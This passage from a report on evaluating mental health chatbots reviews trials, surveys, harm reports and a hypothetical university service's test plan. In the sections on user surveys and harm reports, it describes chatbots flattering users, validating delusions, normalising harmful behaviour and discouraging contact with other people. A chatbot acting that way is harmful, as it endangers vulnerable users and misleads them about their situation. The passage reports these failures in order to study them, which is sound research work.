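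Dartmouth's publicity article, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), gives a different impression of the size of the benefit by reporting that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average. That figure is the change within the Therabot group. Scores fell by 7.93 points in that group, but they also fell by 4.22 points, more than half as much, in the waiting-list group. In the same article, Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients.

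Clinicians often regard a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9 as meaningful for an individual. If changes in score followed a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations suggest that about 57% of Therabot users and 35% of people on the waiting list would have improved by at least that much after four weeks. This estimated difference of about 22 people in every 100 is easier for a clinic to use than a 51% reduction.

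Participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages and spent an average of just over six hours with it, although the number of messages ranged from one to 1,557. They rated their therapeutic alliance, meaning the trust and collaboration between client and therapist, about as highly as outpatients in another study rated theirs with human therapists. A questionnaire about therapists may measure something different when people answer it about software.

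Accounts of the trial disagree about when people reviewed Therabot's messages. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed all of them before participants received them. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a detailed commentary on the paper, describes a review after Therabot had sent them. Staff contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies and stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns. The review almost certainly came afterwards, because staff would not have needed to correct messages that participants had never received.

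Because of this order, participants read Therabot's replies unedited. The trial is therefore better evidence about the chatbot itself than Golden and Aboujaoude suggest, although it did not test Therabot without supervision. If Therabot sent one reply to each user message, staff corrected only about one reply in 2,100. But staff intervened 28 times, or roughly once for every four users. A company that released a similar chatbot without such a team could not assume that its users would be as safe.

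The trial has other limits. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. About 27% were receiving other treatment, and around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. People who respond to an advertisement for an AI therapist are probably more open to the idea than most patients. However, only seven people dropped out over eight weeks, so missing data are unlikely to explain the result.

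A larger follow-up trial, preferably with an active comparison, would help, but none has appeared. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) mentions several trials in clinical settings that were about to finish or start in July 2026, but gives no results. It also notes that Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to bring Therabot to market, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the trial. As of August, Therabot was available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

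### Trials with other comparisons

Four trials of other generative chatbots appeared in 2026, and each compared the chatbot with something more than a waiting list. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Limbic Care against a digital workbook with the same exercises. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the therapy chatbot ChatMind with ChatGPT. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot called Kai with face-to-face group therapy. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the fourth trial, which gave new and expectant mothers either access to a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's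 books.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic Care | 540 US adults with raised symptoms | Workbook | 6 weeks | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| ChatMind | 147 adults | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| | | No intervention | | Better on one of two scales | No clear difference |
| Kai | 995 Israeli students in distress | Group therapy | 12 weeks | No clear difference | Better by 2.2 points |
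| | | Waiting list | | Better by 2.0 points | Better by 2.2 points |
| Maternal health chatbot | 400 mothers and pregnant women from minority groups | Children's books | 12 months | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The Limbic Care trial is the best test of whether conversation itself adds anything, because both groups had the same course of cognitive behavioural therapy. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. An evaluator who treated time spent as a sign of benefit would have wrongly concluded that the app worked better. The null result is more credible because the company that makes the app ran the trial and had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more.

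McFadyen and colleagues also found that anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but these people may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with. In the trial with mothers, those who used the chatbot more were more anxious, perhaps because anxious mothers had more questions. Random assignment makes the trial groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make heavy and light users within a group comparable.

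ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT, although its developers had designed it for solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small steps towards a goal. Both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 scores by a little under half a standard deviation more than no intervention did. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either chatbot, as Kuta and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect only a very large effect of 1.24 standard deviations. In the ChatMind group, 39% of participants completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

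*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot Kai appears to have reduced anxiety more than group therapy led by human therapists, but that the group therapy did no better than the waiting list. An active comparison is a demanding test only if the comparison treatment works, so a reader would want to know how many sessions the students attended before concluding that a chatbot can replace group therapy. Kai and group therapy did not differ on depression after statistical adjustment. The lead author is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

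Kai's advantage looks larger when measured by remission rate. According to HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*, 57.9% of Kai users who started with clinical anxiety no longer had it after 12 weeks, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. A one-point improvement can move someone from just above a cut-off to just below it, so evaluators should read remission rates together with average changes.

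The trial with mothers gave a fairly precise null result. PHQ-9 change differed by 0.23 points in the chatbot's favour (95% confidence interval from 1.05 points better to 0.59 points worse), which rules out an average benefit of much more than one point. But the chatbot probably wasn't designed to treat depression. A registry entry that matches the trial, FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, describes it as an educational tool called Rosie that answers health questions. The null result is evidence against expecting a health information chatbot to improve mental health as a side effect, but only weak evidence about therapy chatbots.

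Pooled results are also mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found almost no effect on anxiety across eight studies (d = −0.03) but a moderate reduction in depression across ten (d = −0.40). The depression results varied widely between studies, and an average across different chatbots and comparison groups is hard to apply to any one product.

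### Choosing participants, outcomes and length

Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool. The trial with mothers selected participants by ethnicity, pregnancy and the baby's age, but not by symptoms. About one in eight women have depressive symptoms around pregnancy and birth, according to *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026). Many participants may therefore have had little room to improve. For example, someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 3 can't improve by 5 points.

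Trials often exclude the people at greatest risk. McFadyen and colleagues left out anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kuta and colleagues left out anyone in psychiatric treatment. These exclusions are reasonable precautions in an early trial, but they mean that a counselling service whose students sometimes disclose suicidal thoughts can't rely on either trial to show that a chatbot is safe for those students.

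Researchers should name one primary outcome before the trial starts, because the result may depend on the questionnaire. Kuta and colleagues measured depression with two questionnaires. ChatMind users improved significantly more than people who received no intervention on the PHQ-9, but not on a second scale that also covers how much depression interferes with daily life. A trial with five independent outcomes has a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level even if the intervention has no real effect on any of them. Shoshani and colleagues had five primary outcomes, but chance is an unlikely explanation for their anxiety result because its confidence intervals were far from zero.

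Registering the plan publicly makes it harder to change the chosen outcome later, if researchers do it in time. McFadyen and colleagues call their trial pre-registered, but the registration is dated 10 June 2024, five days after they invited participants to start. They had probably not seen any results by then. They also disclose that they set the minimum symptom scores one point lower than planned.

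Symptom scores leave out much of what people want from treatment. Arnaout and colleagues suggest checking whether a chatbot also improves daily functioning, relationships, work and participation in the community. These don't always improve when symptoms do. A student might feel less low because she talks to Lantern every evening, but stop answering her friends' messages. The service could ask both groups how many classes they missed in the past two weeks, how often they saw friends, and whether they had someone to turn to in a crisis. With students' consent, it could also check attendance records, which don't depend on how students feel about the chatbot.

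The trial also has to last long enough to show whether a benefit persists. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so a three-week trial can capture little more than a first reaction. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that novelty may have contributed to Therabot's results. Shoshani and colleagues followed students for three months after the programme ended and found that the gains in well-being persisted. But many students had stopped responding by then, and those who remained may have been the ones who felt better. Researchers can limit this problem by budgeting for phone calls to people who drop out, so that they answer at least the main questionnaire.

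### Recording harm and supervision

Average scores can improve in a trial even when some people get worse. If PHQ-9 scores fall by an average of 6 points with a standard deviation of 6, and the changes follow a bell curve, about three people in 100 will get worse by 5 points or more. A trial should define deterioration in advance and report how many people in each group met the definition.

Adverse events are harder to count fairly, because researchers can read chatbot users' messages but have no similar record for people on a waiting list. If staff learn about suicidal thoughts mainly from chats, the chatbot group will seem to have more of them. Asking every group the same questions each week largely avoids this. The questions should cover self-harm, emergency visits, stopping medication, conflict with family and distress caused by the chatbot.

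*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that few monitored adverse events systematically. Most crisis referral procedures were underdeveloped. Some studies documented chatbots missing suicidal thoughts or giving wrong clinical information.

A small trial can miss rare harms, even with careful monitoring. McFadyen and colleagues found no difference in adverse events between Limbic Care and the workbook. But if the app seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 322 would have only about a 28% chance of including at least one such case.

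Some effects could be good or bad, depending on the person. Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This is good if they have recovered, but bad if they are still ill and have settled for a chatbot. Researchers could tell these cases apart by reporting the change for people whose symptoms remained severe.

Human supervision is part of what a trial tests. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai alerts a support team, on call around the clock, when it detects a serious risk. A university that bought Kai without that team would be buying something Shoshani and colleagues did not test. Trial reports should state who read the conversations, how soon, and how often they stepped in. Once a chatbot has done well under close supervision, a later trial could randomly assign people to the same or lighter supervision to see whether lighter supervision is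 less safe.

### A project that tested in stages

Researchers can test a tool in stages instead of starting with a full trial. Sharma and colleagues did this with their tool for reframing negative thoughts, in work published in 2023 and 2024. The models behind it are now old, but the sequence of tests is still a good example.

The researchers first used the psychology literature to identify seven qualities that make a reframed thought good, such as being empathic, specific or positive. Mental health practitioners helped them check automated measures of each quality. Practitioners also wrote reframed thoughts, which the team used to build the model. If someone thinks, "I failed the exam, so I'll never be a nurse," a very positive reframe might be "Everything will work out," while a more specific one might be "I failed one exam, and I can retake it in June."

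The team then ran a randomised field study with 2,067 people on the Mental Health America website. Participants generally preferred empathic or specific reframes to very positive ones. Rewarding the model for cheerful language would therefore have made it worse, and developers could not have detected the mistake from any accuracy score.

The team studied the complete tool only after that. About two thirds of the 15,531 participants reported less intense negative emotions. With fewer participants, the team might have missed that the tool worked less well for teenagers and never tested the simpler wording that teenagers found more helpful.

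People rated their emotions immediately before and after using the tool, and the two-thirds figure has no untreated comparison group, so some of them might have felt better after ten minutes of writing about the problem on their own. The project shows how to improve a single exercise, but not that the exercise relieves depression over several weeks.

### The objection that trials are too slow

Developers sometimes object that trials can't keep up with models that change every few months. The trial with mothers, for example, enrolled its first participants in October 2023, finished following them in December 2025, and had results in print by November 2026. Therabot ran on versions of Falcon and Llama 2, two models from 2023 that few developers would have chosen for a new chatbot by the time its trial appeared.

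Part of the delay comes after the trial ends and has little to do with randomisation. McFadyen and colleagues ran their trial in six weeks, from 5 June to 17 July 2024, but the paper appeared in January 2026. Shoshani and colleagues started in April 2025, gave students a 12-week programme and a three-month follow-up, and published a year after they began. Teams could shorten the wait by posting their main results in a public registry as soon as they have analysed them.

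Adaptive designs can also save time. Researchers set rules beforehand for changing the trial as results come in. They might stop early if a chatbot is clearly harmful, drop the weaker of two versions, or add a new one. If Lantern's supplier released a new model halfway through, the service could add a third group and compare it with students who joined the website group during the same months. The statistics are more complicated, though. If researchers check the results five times and accept a 5% risk of a false positive at each check, the overall risk rises to about 14%, so they need to set a stricter limit for each check from the start. And if a benefit takes eight weeks to appear, they still need to follow the users of every new version for at least eight weeks.

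Researchers can also test the parts of a service that change less often, such as the exercises, the reminders, or a weekly call from a counsellor. A trial could give everyone the same chatbot and randomly assign half of them to receive the calls. The result would probably remain useful after a model update, although the calls might add more or less if the chatbot became much better or worse at keeping people engaged. Similarly, the Limbic Care result is evidence about delivering a course through conversation instead of a workbook. A newer model might do better, but the developer would have to show that it does.

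The Lantern plan already calls for new safety tests after each model update, and a new trial may be necessary only when the change is large. The service could also randomly assign new users to the old or the new version for a month and compare symptoms, dropout and adverse events. The supplier would have to keep the old version running, which the service can ask for in the contract. With a few hundred users, the comparison would detect only fairly large differences, but those are the ones the service most needs to know about.

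A trial of last year's model can't show that this year's works. But developers can't replace trials with the new model's higher scores, because participants in Bean and colleagues' study did no better with models that had scored almost 95% on their own than without them. A company that says its product changes too quickly to test could keep one version unchanged for 12 weeks and test that.

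## Learning from users' first-hand experience

A trial may show that depression scores fell more with a chatbot than with a website, but not why one student deleted the chatbot after a week or why another told it things she has never told a counsellor. To find that out, evaluators have to ask people who have used the tool or had mental health problems. Their answers may also reveal harms that nobody thought to measure.

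### What each method can establish

| Method | What participants do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Describe what they did and why | Reasons, and problems the evaluator had not thought of | How common they are |
| Diaries | Write a few lines after each use, for weeks | How use and mood change over time | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Surveys | Answer fixed questions | How common an experience is among those who answer | Anything the questions leave out |
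| Public posts and donated chats | Post for their own reasons, or hand over old conversations | What people wrote at the time | What happened afterwards, and what other people would have written |
| Rating panels | Score the same set of replies | Which replies users prefer, and where they differ | How they would react in a real crisis |
| Co-design | Help choose the criteria, scenarios and pass marks | Whether the evaluation covers what matters to users | Whether the tool meets the criteria |

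Interviews are better for finding problems than for counting them. If one user in ten has a particular problem, a random sample of 17 users has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. But if three of the 17 mention it, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. Most interviewees also volunteer to take part, which makes the count even less reliable.

Diaries depend less on memory than retrospective accounts do. Someone looking back over a year will probably remember the best and worst conversations. Diary entries from the same evening and the next morning might show that the relief from a conversation lasted an hour. Long studies have been rare. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders who use LLMs, reports that most research on earlier chatbots examined feasibility and acceptability, not longer-term effects.

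Chat records don't depend on users' memory. Transluce has released MHUsage, a privacy-preserving dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. But a chat record ends when the person closes the app, so it can't show whether they then phoned a friend or hurt themselves.

In co-design, users help decide what counts as a good result before anyone collects data. Asking two students to comment on a finished questionnaire is useful, but by then the service has already made most of the important choices.

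### Satisfaction, use and benefit

*User experience and safety of generative AI-based mental health chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and Vigo, 2026) defines user experience broadly, as people's perceptions and responses when they use a product or expect to use it. The definition includes acceptability, usability, engagement and perceived impact, and the paper treats safety separately. A user can be satisfied with a chatbot, feel understood by it and use it every night, yet be no better off than if they had never used it.

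Diel and colleagues surveyed patients at a German psychotherapy clinic and asked those who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health to rate the experience from 0 to 100. The 185 who did gave average ratings of 72 for how understandable the replies were, 57 for usefulness, 54 for feeling emotionally understood and 50 for trust. Ratings for feeling understood varied widely, so probably few patients gave a score near the average of 54.

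Continued use of a chatbot was a poor guide to whether it helped. Of the 22 daily users who had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, 13 had found it unhelpful. They may have kept using it because they valued it for other things, had nobody else to talk to, or found it hard to stop. Counting daily use as success would have included a patient who wrote of using a chatbot far too much and being unable to stop.

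The clinic invited every new patient over six months, and 812 of 1,048 answered the main question. Its figures therefore depend less on who volunteers than those of most surveys of chatbot users. Patients who had never had psychotherapy were about as likely to have used a chatbot (27%) as those currently in treatment (32%), so lack of treatment doesn't seem to be the main reason patients use them.

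### Interviews about a depression chatbot

In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 US adults clinically diagnosed with depression while they tried Zenny, a chatbot the team had built on GPT-4o. The researchers wrote four scenarios using strategies that people with depression had recommended in earlier research, to avoid the risk of distressing participants by asking them to type in their own worst experiences. Participants asked Zenny about setting small goals, explaining depression to someone they trusted, leaving the house more often, or changing therapists. They could also ask a question of their own.

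The team identified five things participants valued: information, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and crisis management. Accuracy mattered to them for personal reasons. One participant once asked ChatGPT what share of people with borderline personality disorder die by suicide, and it wrongly answered around 80%. She suspected it had confused attempts with deaths. This would count as only one error on a knowledge test, even though a person with that diagnosis might read it as a prediction about herself.

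Participants liked being able to get support at any time, but still preferred to get it from people. They also wanted advice that fitted their lives, which requires telling the chatbot more, and seven of them worried about privacy. Yoo and colleagues cite research in which privacy experts focused on encryption and passwords, while users worried about exploitation and violations of health privacy law. A chatbot could therefore pass a security audit without addressing users' worries.

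Yoo and colleagues deliberately left crises out of the scenarios, but participants raised the subject anyway, which suggests that it mattered to them. The prominence of information is weaker evidence of what mattered to participants, because all four scenarios involved asking for advice, as the researchers acknowledge.

Most participants were enthusiastic, and one found the technology shockingly helpful. Yoo and colleagues were struck by the contrast with researchers' concerns about such chatbots. The study's design may partly explain this contrast. Participants used Zenny for less than an hour, on topics the team had tested beforehand, while an interviewer watched their screens, so they had little chance to see it fail. All of them had used AI chatbots before, so the study left out people who avoid them.

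### Why people confide in a chatbot

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied people with more serious problems. They used software to search 3.3 million Reddit posts and found about 2,000 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They developed 27 codes from 230 of these posts to describe what led people to use AI, what happened and how they felt about it. Three raters agreed only moderately in applying the codes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48), so the codes are a poor basis for counting posts. The team used them to write survey questions instead.

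The survey covered 202 US adults from an online panel who had used AI for emotional support in the past year. During that year, each had also had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. They could choose several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62% |
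| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40% |
| Could not afford professional support | 31% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 28% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21% |

One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody would be left to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. A chatbot that tells such a person to contact a professional is repeating advice they are already afraid to follow.

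These percentages do not show that cost matters little in general. The list had more reasons related to other people than to access to care, and 71% of participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. In KFF's representative survey, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health.

Three quarters of participants said AI was often or very often helpful or relieving, and only 3% said it was harmful that often. Yet 54% reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. A survey that asked only about satisfaction would have missed most of these problems.

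Participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits to the others, although with roughly 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small difference. Those with suicidal thoughts reported more of the dangerous chatbot behaviour (d = 0.57) and more reliance on AI (d = 0.47). Of the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients that year, 19 reported at least one dangerous behaviour. People who used AI more often did not report more of these behaviours, so heavier use doesn't explain the pattern.

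Chatbots may respond worse to people with more serious problems, or such people may have more conversations in which a reply can go badly wrong. Distress may also affect what people remember. The researchers had no chat records to check, and the survey covered a whole year at once, so it can't show whether the problems or the bad replies came first.

The German results look much less favourable, with 82 of 121 patients saying a chatbot had been unhelpful in a crisis. Of the 107 people in the US survey who considered it very or extremely important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 said AI often or almost always helped with this. The questions differ, and the US survey recruited people who had used AI specifically for emotional support, while the German clinic also included patients who had tried it once. A chatbot can also be comforting most of the time but of little use in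 a crisis, so evaluators should ask about crises separately.

### How these findings change a test plan

The table applies the findings to the counselling service's plan for Lantern.

| What users reported | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Many did not want to burden others | Add test conversations with a student who has friends but won't "bother" them, and check whether Lantern responds to that worry |
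| Some feared what a professional might do | Ask students to write messages about such fears, and check that Lantern accurately describes what the service would do |
| Those with suicidal thoughts reported more harm | Report results separately for students with recent suicidal thoughts |
| Some chatbots discouraged contact with others | Ask every week whether Lantern has put the student off talking to someone |
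| Repetition and forgotten details made some feel worse | Spread some test conversations over several sessions |
| Advice to seek professional help was common but had no clear link to seeking it | Record whether students contacted anyone, as well as whether Lantern gave them a number |

Reporting separate results for students with recent suicidal thoughts requires enough of them in the study. If one student in ten has had such thoughts, the pilot with 40 students would include about four of them, and the trial with 260 would include about 26. The service would therefore probably have to pool its data with other universities.

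The finding about referrals matters because chatbots score higher on most crisis tests when they make them. In the US survey, 89% of participants had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved of it. But Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable association between these suggestions and contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). People with supportive friends may have mentioned them more, which would prompt the chatbot to suggest them. The service could test this by randomly assigning students with ordinary low mood to versions of Lantern that word the suggestion differently but keep the same crisis information.

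### Reports from people who were harmed

A general survey may miss people who believe that a chatbot harmed them, so researchers also collect reports from those who come forward. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed reports submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

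Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third settled disagreements. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Social isolation appeared in 57% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%.

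First-hand and second-hand accounts each miss things. Relatives can't see everything a person thought or typed, but they described a loss of insight more often than users did, perhaps because someone in an acute delusional episode may not recognise it. Relatives may also have reported more severe cases. All four reports of death by suicide were necessarily second-hand.

The forms also affected the results. Of the first-hand reports, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the second-hand ones. The published form for relatives has no question about earlier diagnoses, so we can learn very little about the two groups from this gap. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome may have occurred even if a report doesn't mention it.

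A single credible report can justify investigating a kind of harm, and drug regulators use reports of side effects in a similar way. But as with the lawsuits against OpenAI, the number of reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people were harmed and didn't report it. The proportion of people harmed by chatbots who have delusions may also differ from 55%, since those who seek out a support group may differ from the rest.

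The reports can't establish cause either. Some people may have become ill first and then used a chatbot more. Only 86 reports gave a usable date, and many of these described harms that began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Growing use could also explain the timing, and so could the opening of the form that August, since people tend to report recent events.

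The raters disagreed fairly often about whether a report described a delusion (kappa = 0.52), which is understandable because they had only short accounts and no interviews. Follow-up interviews and chat records from people willing to share them would help.

Evaluators can still turn the reports into tests. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, whereas most simulated conversations last only 10 or 20 turns. A better test would include a user who returns over many sessions, sleeps less and becomes convinced that the chatbot is alive.

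### MindBench

MindBench is an attempt to include patients and families in evaluation from the start. None of the seven frameworks that Golden and Aboujaoude compared reported doing so. The platform comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a large US organisation of people with mental illness and their families. In *Mindbench.ai*, Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) describe the platform's four parts.

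| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Technical profile | 107 questions on matters such as privacy, data storage and memory, with yes/no or numerical answers |
| Conversational profile | The chatbot's usual style, as measured by personality questionnaires |
| Benchmarks | How closely a model's ratings of possible replies or clinical decisions match experts' ratings |
| Reasoning analysis | The explanations a model gives for its ratings |

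Dwyer and colleagues took 48 of the technical questions from their earlier database of mental health apps and added 59. They asked for comments from a patient advisory board, users of the database and people at public webinars, but the main text gives no example of a question that patients changed.

NAMI's members have a larger role in the benchmarks it is developing with the hospital. According to NAMI's *FAQ*, people with first-hand experience, family members and volunteers will help write scenarios, define what "safe and supportive" means and review AI replies. The early work covers crisis response, accuracy, and whether replies are supportive and respectful across cultures. NAMI says it will not endorse any product, so users will have to compare the results themselves.

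So far, the team has mainly published a design. The 2025 paper presents a test version of the platform, with a suicide response questionnaire and 75 clinical cases written with psychiatry residents. Experts were still rating and validating cases. On their project page, *MindBench.ai*, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and NAMI say they are building the resource.

The benchmark format is also limited because a model rates replies that someone else has written. It could recognise a good reply but write a bad one, which patients might notice. The personality profiles seem less useful. They include the Myers-Briggs and Enneagram types, and what appears to be an unfinished sentence in the paper leaves it unclear whether the reference ranges come from therapists or the general population. Dwyer and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs benchmarks of how sustained use affects patients.

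### When users and clinicians disagree

One patient at the German clinic was using a chatbot to lose weight despite having bulimia. Another asked it what swollen lymph nodes feel like and whether they could mean cancer. Both patients might give a helpful answer the highest rating, while a clinician would worry that it was reinforcing an eating disorder or health anxiety.

Clinicians can miss harm too. In the US survey, 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received more of them reported worse outcomes (r = .37). The correlation for flattery was about the same (r = .39). A clinician who reads a generic reply once may find it dull but safe, and not realize that someone who gets it for the fifth time may feel that there is no point in asking for help.

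The hardest disagreements are about crises. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a person who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The participants' favourite was to acknowledge the disclosure and then show standard crisis resources. They were divided over immediately connecting the person to a human, with 22% ranking it first and 25% ranking it last.

The researchers also calculated how strongly people preferred crisis resources or a handover to further conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. As a group, people at higher risk were therefore close to indifferent, or evenly split, rather than opposed to a handover.

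A clinician could object that people in a crisis may not be able to judge what will keep them alive, and that a survey can't include anyone who died. A user could reply that a handover protects nobody if it makes the person close the app. Both arguments depend on what people would do next, which a ranking of hypothetical replies can't settle. Neither side is united, either, since Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists also disagree with one another. And few evaluations consider the perspectives of both users and therapists, according to *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*

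The counselling service could handle disagreements about Lantern as follows:

1. Three counsellors and at least six students with first-hand experience rate the same conversations separately. The students include some who gave up on chatbots.
2. Counsellors rate the risk. Students record whether the reply would make them feel better or worse, and what they would do next.
3. Anyone who considers a reply harmful writes down who could be harmed and how.
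4. A facilitator with no stake in Lantern identifies what each disagreement is about: a fact, a prediction or a preference.
5. The service checks facts, tests predictions where it can do so safely, and lets each user choose where only preferences differ.
6. If anyone gives a credible account of how a reply could lead to death or serious injury, the service doesn't release that reply, however popular it is.
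7. If students say they would ignore a safe reply, the service rewrites it and both groups rate it again.

Counsellors could use the sixth step to block almost anything, because nearly every reply carries some risk. The step therefore requires a written account and gives students the same power. The group that decides on Lantern's release, which includes two students, judges whether an account is credible and publishes any remaining disagreement.

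The service's records might look like this:

| Lantern's reply | Students | Counsellors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a student with bulimia a diet plan | Four of six find it useful | It could make the illness worse | Block it, and write a reply that acknowledges the request and offers other help |
| Lists three helplines as soon as a student mentions suicide | Four of six would close the app | It is safe and complete | Keep the numbers, but acknowledge the disclosure first and ask what makes calling hard |
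| Mentions something the student said last week | Three like it, three feel watched | It provides useful continuity | Let students turn the memory off |

### Payment, support and privacy

The service should pay students for their time, including training, at the rate it would pay any other outside adviser. They should get the full amount even if they stop halfway, or some will carry on because they need the money. Payment may affect benefits, so the service should check this with each person beforehand. Seven of the 17 people Yoo and colleagues interviewed were out of work or unable to work.

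Reading conversations about suicide can distress people whether or not they have been suicidal. Yoo and colleagues gave participants a list of crisis services, tested Zenny's replies in advance and had an experienced interviewer lead or observe each session. When one participant became agitated while talking about family, the interviewer paused and checked whether the participant was comfortable continuing. The counselling service could also limit each session to about ten conversations, let students skip any topic without giving a reason, and have someone call them the next day. The caller should not be one of the counsellors whose ratings the students are challenging.

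Students may want to criticise the service that treats them, so their names should be stored separately from their comments, and their own counsellors should not see who said what. Before they begin, the service has to explain when it would break confidentiality, for instance if someone's life were in immediate danger. Donated chats need extra care because they often contain details about friends and family who never agreed to take part. Donors should be able to delete passages before donating, and to withdraw the rest at any time up to an agreed date.

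Public posts also need protection. Varadarajan and colleagues did not ask the Reddit users for consent, and they acknowledge that some may have written only for their peers. They kept no usernames or links, paraphrased the posts they used as examples, and will not distribute the collection. Paraphrasing matters because anyone can find a post's writer by searching online for an exact quotation.

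## Checking social context, fairness and fit with services

Students who test Lantern can report how its replies affect them. Whether they get better also depends on their language, their families, their money and the services nearby. Evaluators need to check these too, and look separately at groups whose results an average may hide.

### What social context adds to a test

*From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that depression detection models may rely on direct emotional disclosure, which is a Western norm. In other cultures, distress may show in physical complaints or social withdrawal. Suppose two students are equally depressed. One writes that she feels worthless, and the other writes that his chest is heavy, he hardly eats and he has stopped going to Friday prayers. A tool that looks for statements about feelings would probably flag only the first student.

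A "heavy chest" can be an idiom of distress, a community's expression for suffering that outsiders may take literally. Even an accurate translation of the test doesn't solve this problem, because the tool may still check for the wrong signs.

The counselling service could add conversations like these to its tests of Lantern:

| Context | What the student writes | What Lantern should do |
|---|---|---|
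| Idioms of distress | Mentions only headaches and exhaustion | Ask about mood without ruling out a physical illness |
| Stigma | Fears that a diagnosis would shame the family | Explain who can see the service's records |
| Family | Shares a room with a brother who reads his phone | Offer help that leaves no messages on the phone |
| Cost | Can't afford the bus to the clinic | Suggest free help by phone or on campus |
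| Access | Has already heard that the wait is six weeks | Acknowledge the wait and offer something in the meantime |

Students from these backgrounds should write the messages and rate the replies. Toplu argues in the essay *From Checklists To Care* that a system can follow every rule and still leave someone feeling misunderstood, and an outsider may not notice when that happens.

### When a correct referral fails

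Most crisis tests count a referral as a success as soon as the chatbot makes it. Suppose Lantern correctly advises 100 students to see a professional. If 80 are willing to go, 60 of them can afford it, and 30 of those get an appointment within a month, 70 students are still without care at the end of that month.

Services may be unavailable even in rich places. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports waits of up to 100 weeks at Hong Kong's public psychiatric clinics for people in relatively stable condition. People may also avoid a service that is free and available the next day, for example because they fear being admitted to hospital. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, a study in north-west England, bisexual and gender minority participants preferred to refer themselves because it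 was more anonymous and they expected less judgement.

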